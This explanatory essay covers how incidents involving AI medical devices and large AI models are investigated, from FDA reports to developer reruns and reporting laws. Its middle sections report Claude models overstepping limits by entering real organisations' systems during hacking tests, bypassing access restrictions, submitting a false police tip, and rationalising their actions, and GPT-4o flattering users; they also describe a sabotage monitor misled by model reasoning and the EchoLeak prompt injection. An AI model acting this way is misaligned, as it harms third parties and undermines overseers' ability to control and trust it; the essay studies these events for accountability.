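FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate event rates, track changes in those rates or compare devices. It says the reports alone cannot establish what caused an event, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and often nobody has verified what happened or examined the device. As with Tesla's crash reports, there is also no record of how much people used the product.

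The news investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compares reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, from before and after its maker added machine learning in 2021. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has received more reports since. An increase could mean that the AI made surgery more dangerous, that more surgeons used the system, or that people became more willing to report problems with it.

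### Which reports are about AI?

*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the naming system for medical devices has no AI-specific codes, so a simple search of MAUDE cannot pick out reports about AI devices. The researchers had to screen reports by hand because automated text analysis was not accurate enough.

A problem with a device that uses AI may have nothing to do with the AI. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on AI devices to see whether such reports could support a patient safety programme that President Biden had called for. They judged 108 of the reports (25%) potentially related to AI, and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share in which AI played a part could therefore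 be as high as 60%, or 25% or less if AI played no part in the unclear reports.

Researchers who start from different lists of AI devices also find very different sets of reports. An Australian team found 266 reports on 25 devices from January 2015 to October 2021. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports in each set are missing from the other.

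A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the Australian team's 266 reports. In the larger set, the only product categories with that many reports are a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor (275). The mammography machine may be absent from that set because Babic and colleagues included only devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) route, which is for products similar to ones already on sale. The Australian team excluded blood glucose meters because it found no evidence of machine learning in the meters themselves. If it was right, 29% of the reports in the larger set may not concern AI devices.

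### Input problems and user errors

The Australian team classed 218 reports, 82% of its total, as problems with the data going into the device. Only 15 of these described flawed data, such as images with parts cut off. In the other 203, the device had captured no data at all, so no bad data reached an algorithm. Most of those 203 involved mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself, and most concerned the mammography machine.

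The result depends heavily on that one machine. If all of its reports were input problems, excluding them would lower the share of input problems from 82% to 41% and raise the share of algorithm errors from 9% to 30%.

The team's other main finding is that problems with how people used a device were four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. The reporting rules alone could produce much of this difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, but a user's harmless mistake is not a malfunction, so it usually goes unreported. If device problems were fully reported, just 57 missing reports of harmless mistakes, across 25 devices and almost seven years, would make the two rates of harm equal.

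Manufacturers, who wrote 241 of the 266 reports, also have some reason to blame users. The study quotes several reports in which the manufacturer attributed the event to the user and added that the device had worked as designed.

### Blank fields and a few dominant products

Babic and colleagues checked how much of each report was filled in. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, its date from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. They also write that 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, but their counts give 65%. All four fields were missing more often in reports on AI devices than in reports on devices in general. The missing locations matter because machine-learning software can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

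According to the same paper, fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for other devices. Its table does not support the 98% figure. The four largest product categories account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and a category can include several devices. The intended figure may have been five per cent of devices, since it is hard to believe that fewer than five products generate 85% of all other device reports.

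The reports are still very concentrated, with 63% about the microbe identifier and the glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues rightly don't conclude that these are bad products, because their makers may just be unusually diligent about reporting. They contrast these devices with a remote heart rate monitor that had only two reports. In both cases, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended recipients.

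The event categories are unreliable too. Only two of the 943 reports are classed as deaths. Both concern users of the glucose monitor, and the relative who reported the death did not blame the device in either case.

### One report: a false negative on a heart scan

HeartFlow's software estimates from a CT scan whether a narrowed artery is restricting blood flow to the heart. Machine learning traces the arteries, and a physics model then calculates the pressure in them. Babic and colleagues describe a report about a patient whose January 2019 analysis was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and the result was found to be a false negative during another CT scan. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation.

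HeartFlow investigated and, as the paper summarizes it, blamed "an analyst's mistake rather than a problem with the device software itself". Babic and colleagues accept this and argue that the report should not have been classed as an injury. But the FDA's rules count user error among the factors that can make an injury reportable, so the classification was probably correct.

The facts in that summary fit at least five explanations.

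| Possible cause | How it could give a negative result | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Movement or calcium deposits spoiled the scan | The original scan and its quality checks |
| Software version | The release in use had a fault that others lacked | The version number, and a rerun of the scan on other releases |
| Model error | The model traced the artery as wider than it was | The model's tracing before anyone edited it |
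| User action | The analyst introduced an error or approved a wrong tracing | A log of the analyst's edits |
| Change in the patient | The artery narrowed after the first scan | The dates of both scans, and a fresh reading of the first |

The software version deserves more attention than it usually gets, because two reports with the same product name may concern software that behaves differently. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates.

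HeartFlow's explanation could be true and still leave out a model error. If the analyst's job was to check the model's tracing, and the tracing was wrong, the model made the mistake and the analyst failed to catch it. Uber's operator in Tempe had much the same job. It is also unclear whether this analyst worked for the hospital or for HeartFlow. If HeartFlow employed the analyst, the mistake was part of the service the company sold, and calling it a user error would be misleading.

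The Australian team also describes a false negative from this type of software, which may be the same event. The software estimates the pressure beyond a narrowing as a fraction of the pressure before it, and doctors usually treat 0.80 or less as a sign of restricted flow. The estimate for one artery fell from 0.83 in the first analysis to less than 0.50 in the second, and the estimate for another fell from 0.92 to 0.74. If both analyses used the same scan, the scan was good enough and the patient had not changed, so the error arose in the software or in how someone used it. If the second analysis used a new scan, all five explanations remain possible.

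### Why AI errors seldom reach the database

The false negative was discovered because the patient had chest pain and doctors looked again. Many missed findings will never be traced to a device. If a program fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the patient gets a late diagnosis, and nobody may suspect the software. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a 2024 plan for a systematic review, lists failure to connect an event with a device among the reasons for under-reporting. The Australian team searched for reports on programs that detect blocked arteries in the brain and found none, although the FDA had written to health care providers about such programs, warning that some providers might not know what the software was for and that misusing it could lead to misdiagnosis.

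A wrong output may also not count as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease the patient turns out not to have. A perfectly calibrated device would do this for one in five of the patients it gives an 80% chance, so a single case doesn't show a malfunction. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the device is plainly miscalibrated. Even ten of those patients would probably be enough to show this, because about three would have the disease, and a well-calibrated device would produce a result that low less than once in a thousand times. But MAUDE receives reports on single patients, and no doctor has a reason to file one on any of the ten.

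Poor performance on one group of patients is even harder to find this way. Suppose a skin cancer program raises more false alarms on pale skin. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake, and an analyst could see the pattern only by knowing the skin tone of everyone the program examined, including the people it assessed correctly. MAUDE has fields for age, sex and race, but only for patients in a reported event.

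Clinicians may ignore a program that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody has to report this, so a tool could fail throughout a hospital without a single report.

When someone does report a wrong output, the problem codes give little information about its cause. In FDA counts for all devices, updated in October 2026, the most common code was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 250,506 uses. That code could apply whether the cause was a spoiled test strip or a bad algorithm. "Computer Software Problem" had 10,231 uses. Even the international coding scheme used in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) puts AI systems and conventionally written programs in the same top-level category.

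Recalls suggest different problems from those in the reports. MedTech Dive describes a 2025 study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. The stated cause of a recall is probably more reliable than a code on a report, because the manufacturer has usually investigated first. But a measurement error can come from either a faulty sensor or the model.

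### Hazards the reports have revealed

Despite these gaps, a report can reveal a hazard without showing how common it is. Five reports in the Australian team's set concern people who used a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack and received the result "normal sinus rhythm". One person wrote that "it said nothing was wrong" and that this had delayed a trip to hospital. The device can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed the events to use error. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because a frightened person could easily take "normal" to mean safe. The manufacturer could address this with a clearer message on the screen, and could see that the change was worthwhile without knowing how often such events occur.

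In one report on radiotherapy planning software, an incorrectly defined calibration curve caused seven patients to receive more radiation than intended. In another, someone working from home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area, and a later review did not catch the error. Babic and colleagues describe a glucose monitor user who got a wrong reading from expired test strips. Testing a model's accuracy on stored data would not have revealed any of these problems, because they arose from how people set up and used the equipment.

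Other evidence about AI devices in use is scarce. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found that researchers had evaluated only three of the 1,357 cleared devices for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

### Changes in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. The changeover seems to have taken longer, because *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the new system publishes reports faster and its device reports go back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last ten years. This will make searching easier, but the FDA's announcement does not mention any new questions for people filing reports.

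A study in The BMJ suggests that manufacturers' answers are a bigger problem than the search tool. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that manufacturers of all kinds of devices increasingly file summary reports, which can each cover many events. The FDA said in 2019 that it was ending a programme of this kind, but continued the practice through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. In another 11%, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

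Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every three months on changes to an AI device's training data and on where and how it is being used. These reports would help explain a fall in performance, but someone would still have to notice it. Hospitals are better placed to notice a fall because they have both the software's outputs and the patients' eventual diagnoses, and could compare them for every patient. In November 2026 the nonprofit ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it is looking for hospitals to help design the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

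## AI developers' investigations of their own models

A hospital can find out that a device's software is failing by comparing its output with patients' diagnoses, but this comparison doesn't show why. The developers of large AI models have much more evidence, because they hold the logs, code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) and can run the same model again on the same input. In three published investigations, two by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, this access worked well for investigating faults in code that people had written, but much less well for behaviour that a model had learned.

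### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic eventually traced them to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs its models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and made the system select lower-quality responses too often.

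Engineers could find these faults in code and configuration because they knew what the system was supposed to do. They could also test each explanation by repairing the suspected fault and checking whether the symptom stopped. In its status log *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic wrote on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and deployed a mitigation for each, and that it saw no ongoing problems.

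*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that gives dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from 26 August to 5 September. For ten days, either bug could have spoiled a Sonnet 4 answer, and the user had no way to tell which. Anthropic's own checks had missed the faults for weeks, so its statement that there were "no ongoing problems" is weaker evidence than if it had caught them itself. An end to the complaints would be better evidence that the faults were fixed.

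### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. By 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy became more complicated within days. The company first wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to a statement quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's original page, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, already promised changes to the company's core training techniques. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of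 user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

OpenAI relied on its record of what it had changed and its test results. During training, the model learns to produce responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and its other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off.

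Restoring the old version tested whether the update caused the flattery, but not which part of the update did. Separating the effects of just the three changes OpenAI named would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination, each trained separately. Removing one change at a time would not be enough. If the flattery needed all three changes, removing any one would stop it, and each would look like the cause on its own. If any two were sufficient, removing one would make no difference, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that none of the three contributed.

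OpenAI reported no experiments of this kind. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Four days after the rollback began, it probably could not honestly have claimed more than "may have played a part".

### Claude models that entered real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking ability. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. An outside company, Irregular, built the tests, which gave the model a fictional scenario and asked it to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

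Anthropic's July account treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

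Anthropic later re-examined the same logs of those three incidents with new methods. Its researchers stopped the recording of an incident at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen or written, and let the same model continue. They repeated this many times and counted how often the model carried on with what it had been doing. Outsiders could not rerun any of the car crashes in this way.

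| Model | Change to the recording | Reruns in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the outside systems were real | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that they were real | 0% by the same route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23% |
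| | An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |

The starting points and the number of steps differ between models, so the rates are comparable only within each model. For Opus 4.7, most of the 69% consisted of reading pages or data without changing anything.

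The Mythos 5 results count against the July explanation. With the added signs, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. If it had been acting only because it took the target for a simulation, more doubt should have made it stop more often. The results are not quite conclusive, because a model that writes "might be real" may still treat a simulation as more likely, and the flat statement did stop it. After that statement, it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

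Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote in its reasoning that the target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Evidence that the company was real therefore had no effect, but evidence about permission had a large effect. Someone who knew only that two Claude models had entered real systems would probably have attributed both incidents to the same cause.

The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The name did matter, since the model never stopped when the name was fictitious, but the good outcome was mostly luck. Even a complete transcript records only one run, so a careful reader of this one would wrongly conclude that the model backs off once it knows a target is real.

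The reruns also suggested a simple remedy: giving the model a way to quit. The research model had looked for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. When the researchers restarted it from that moment with a command for abandoning the task without penalty, it used the command every time, within four turns. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times. A working command might have prevented both incidents, though Anthropic has studied the fourth in much less depth and did not rerun it.

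All of these reruns have limits. They started with the model's earlier misbehaviour already in its context, which may have encouraged more. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. AI graders did most of the scoring, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every result by hand.

Full access didn't prevent ordinary mistakes either. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to get into several but had entered only one.

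### Why stated reasoning did not settle the cause

Mythos 5's written reasoning was the richest evidence about the model, but also the most misleading. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but something about the situation affected how it interpreted that evidence, or at least what it wrote.

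It is hard to tell whether the model talked itself into a mistake or whether its talk of a simulation had little to do with what drove its actions. Researchers asked it, at many points in the recording, whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in one version of the question, and 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. At least some of its answers therefore depended on who it was told would read them.

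Anthropic's researchers also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, one of these tools produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. The tool can invent things, however, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence and about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

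A model's reasoning can also mislead AI monitors. Anthropic ran a monitor designed to catch sabotage and severe recklessness on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Human investigators may be misled in the same way, and the July account suggests that Anthropic's were.

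### What the training data could and could not explain

The reruns show what made the models stop or continue in a particular situation, but not why training produced models that behave this way. A server fault has a location in the code, whereas a learned tendency is spread across a model's weights by a very large number of small adjustments from many kinds of training task. An influence that looks harmless alone may cause problems only in combination with others, as OpenAI suspected had happened with GPT-4o.

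Anthropic searched its training records for the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5 and did not identify a single root cause. Milder versions appeared in about 2 to 3% of training episodes for most of the models it checked. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training, but it should have risen if training had directly rewarded the behaviour. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic raises the possibility that training on so many simulations taught the model to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure.

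The best evidence about training came from an experiment in which researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it on a wider set of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. Some of these tasks were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The researchers then scored each version's reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where a higher score means more bias. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the copy trained on the wider set of tasks.

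The developer reran the model's training, which no outsider could have done. The results are good evidence that the extra tasks reduce biased reasoning, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented the incident, because the scores come from simulated scenarios rather than from replaying the recorded incident with the retrained copy.

Anthropic also disclosed a decision that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these tasks and one without. It released the one without them because employees found it much more usable, although it did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. But the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which could plausibly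 make a model less likely to check whether it has permission. Comparing the two versions cannot separate these effects.

### The evidence investigators need

Anthropic had full access to the evidence about its own models. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list the evidence other investigators would need in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. The paper looks for causes of incidents in three places: the system's design and training; the context, meaning the task, the tools and the information available; and "cognitive errors", meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. It states explicitly that this term does not assume an agent thinks like a person.

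| Evidence | What it includes | What goes in the incident report | What the developer keeps for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System and user prompts; outside information the model received; logs from the surrounding software; written reasoning; responses and actions; times and identifiers | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete logs |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; code and other artefacts; version and settings; access to the model | Links to public documents; exact version; non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data; changes in each version; secure access for reruns |
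| Tool information | Each tool's identity, version, functions and instructions; access requirements; stored user data; state; errors | Basic description of each tool | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Their example of an incident without this evidence is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public advisories describe what happened but cannot show which explanation is correct, and each would require a different fix. The logs and the model's written reasoning would help, although the Mythos 5 case is a reason not to assume the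 reasoning is accurate.

Some of this evidence may not last long enough for an investigation. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. If a harm takes two months to notice, the log that explains it could easily have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for riskier uses, such as financial decisions, even before anyone reports a problem.

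The access Ezell and colleagues propose would let an outside investigator repeat most of Anthropic's reruns. It would not be enough to explain how a model came to behave as it did, because investigators could run and inspect the model but not train a new version with one part of the training changed. Few organisations other than the developer could afford to retrain a leading model in this way.

### What a developer decides to publish

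Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find. The three investigations are therefore a selected sample, from companies that chose to publish. Users had already noticed the worse answers and the flattery, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to say something about them. But the public might never have connected the hacking incidents to Claude.

The September assessment contains much that is bad for Anthropic, as the law firm's report did for Cruise. The company withdrew its own earlier explanation, admitted a training mistake, and published the full Mythos 5 transcript. Such admissions are more credible than its reassurances, such as its claim that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Outsiders can now check what the model did and wrote, but they would need the same model to repeat the reruns and its weights to repeat the internal analysis.

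Selection also happens inside the company, before anyone decides what to publish. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude recognising its own harmful behaviour and on where Anthropic sets the threshold for severity.

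A month later, the company published a set of cases it considered significantly less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
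- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations. It gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

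One of the organisations, Anthropic, identified itself. On 18 July 2026 it had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. A filter marked the message as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

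CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip and two days before the company published its disclosure. Landymore (2026) emphasises the wait in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

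The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic noticed the tip late, which would be a failure of monitoring, or noticed it early and decided to wait. The police could not have worked this out on their own, because their only trace of the event was a message in a spam filter with nothing to connect it to Anthropic.

"Submitting a sensitive form" accurately describes a false tip about a murder, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the phrase. Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" also seems fair for this one, although that was due to the spam filter, not to anything Anthropic or its model did.

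### Access for outside assessors

Outside assessors can reduce this dependence on the developer's judgement if they can see the evidence and publish what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the hacking incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

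Anthropic went further in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff received access similar to an employee's, which the company compared to having bank examiners on site. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

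These arrangements give assessors much better evidence than any reader of a published report has. But METR and the others, unlike the NTSB, see only what a developer has agreed to show them, and the developer makes the redactions. Readers will have to judge how narrow the redactions are without seeing the redacted material, as they did with Cruise.

### What the law requires developers to report

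Three laws require reports to a public authority. Sidhu and colleagues set out their triggers and most of the deadlines in the table.

| Law | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model against its developer | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
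| New York's RAISE Act | The same events | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Annual reports from that office | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities; 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No general duty to publish reports | Original start date August 2026, but with little practical effect so far |

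Article 73 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. The EU has been postponing the main rules for these systems, for many of them until December 2027, so few providers are likely to have reported under Article 73. Of the three reporting duties, California's is therefore the main one that developers of leading models have to follow now. SB 53 exempts the individual reports from the state's public records law, so researchers will not be able to consult them as they can crash reports.

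Its triggers are also narrow. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the hacking incidents and reported no deaths or injuries, so the incidents probably did not qualify, and neither did the Philadelphia tip. If so, Anthropic was not legally required to tell California about either.

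A separate part of the EU's AI Act, more relevant to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Under the European Commission's template, providers first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive root cause in a final report. Providers can reasonably be asked for a definitive root cause when a request was misrouted, but Anthropic could not identify one for Mythos 5 after six weeks, even with the weights, logs and training data.

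## Whether analysts rereading the same record find the same causes

Anthropic's researchers had the same transcripts and still sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Readers of public records have less evidence, and many of them, like Macrae with the Tempe documents, seem to work alone.

Researchers who test methods of accident analysis distinguish reliability from validity. A method is reliable if different analysts who apply it to the same accident get the same result, or if one analyst gets the same result twice. It is valid if the result is right. Reliability is much easier to measure, because researchers can compare results without knowing whether they are right.

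Analysts can all read a record the same way and still be wrong. For example, Tesla's first reports on robotaxis that people were driving remotely would have led every careful reader to conclude that the software was driving.

Disagreement about causes is weaker evidence of error than disagreement about, say, a car's speed. An accident has many causes, so two analysts can produce different lists that are both correct but incomplete.

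### AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS

Three methods dominate the research on reliability. AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1997, is a diagram that arranges an accident's causes in levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to government at the top, with arrows showing how one cause contributed to another. STAMP, which Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004, treats an accident as a failure of control. In CAST, the version for analysing accidents, the analyst looks for each rule, supervisor or mechanism that should have kept the system safe and works out why it didn't. HFACS, which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation, is a checklist of human and organisational factors in four levels, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences.

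The choice of method can affect which causes analysts find. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals and argued that the causes investigators find reflect the model of accidents built into the manual they use. They called this "what you look for is what you find". Their evidence came from the manuals, so it shows what investigators were told to look for, which may differ from what they looked for in practice.

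### Eight analyses of the Tempe crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods, including the three above, to the Tempe crash. They wanted to recommend one for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. The study came out in March 2019, about eight months before the NTSB's final report, so they worked from the agency's short preliminary report and news stories.

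The methods differed in how much of the wider system they covered. The AcciMap contained 39 decisions, actions and events. Both the AcciMap and the STAMP analysis included the lack of national and international standards for testing automated cars. A timeline method called STEP covered only the driver, the pedestrian, the car and the engineers who had disabled its brakes.

But in all eight analyses, the car did not brake because Uber's engineers had disabled its automatic emergency braking. In the AcciMap account, the car's software identified the pedestrian on its third attempt and sent a braking command, but the brakes did not respond. The NTSB's final report contradicts much of this. The software never recognised a pedestrian, and its own emergency rules, as well as the disabling of the Volvo system, kept the car from braking hard. None of the eight analyses includes those rules.

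The eight methods' agreement on the disabled brakes is not strong confirmation, because one team applied all eight to the same set of facts. A mistake in the team's understanding of those facts would appear in every diagram.

The analyses came closer to the NTSB's later findings on Uber's management. They faulted the company for not identifying risky behaviour in its testing programme and for giving one driver too many tasks, and the NTSB later criticised Uber's risk assessment and oversight of operators. This agreement is only weak support for the analyses, because an analyst could call a company's risk assessment inadequate after almost any accident and would usually be right.

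HFACS also has no natural place for a machine that makes driving decisions, because it dates from a time when people did the flying and driving. In the HFACS analysis, the "unsafe acts" were the pedestrian's failure to use the crossing, the driver's loss of awareness and the driver's alleged use of a phone. The software's misclassification of Herzberg appears one level up, under "technological environment", as a precondition for those acts. Two coders who followed the checklist faithfully could agree completely and still treat the software as a background condition.

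### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 accident reports and label the main cause of each as either "human error" or "other". Each chooses "human error" for 75 reports, and they agree on 80.

| | Coder B: human error | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: human error | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but the coders would often have agreed even if they had handed out their labels at random. The chance that both say "human error" is 0.75 × 0.75, and the chance that both say "other" is 0.25 × 0.25, which makes 0.625 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

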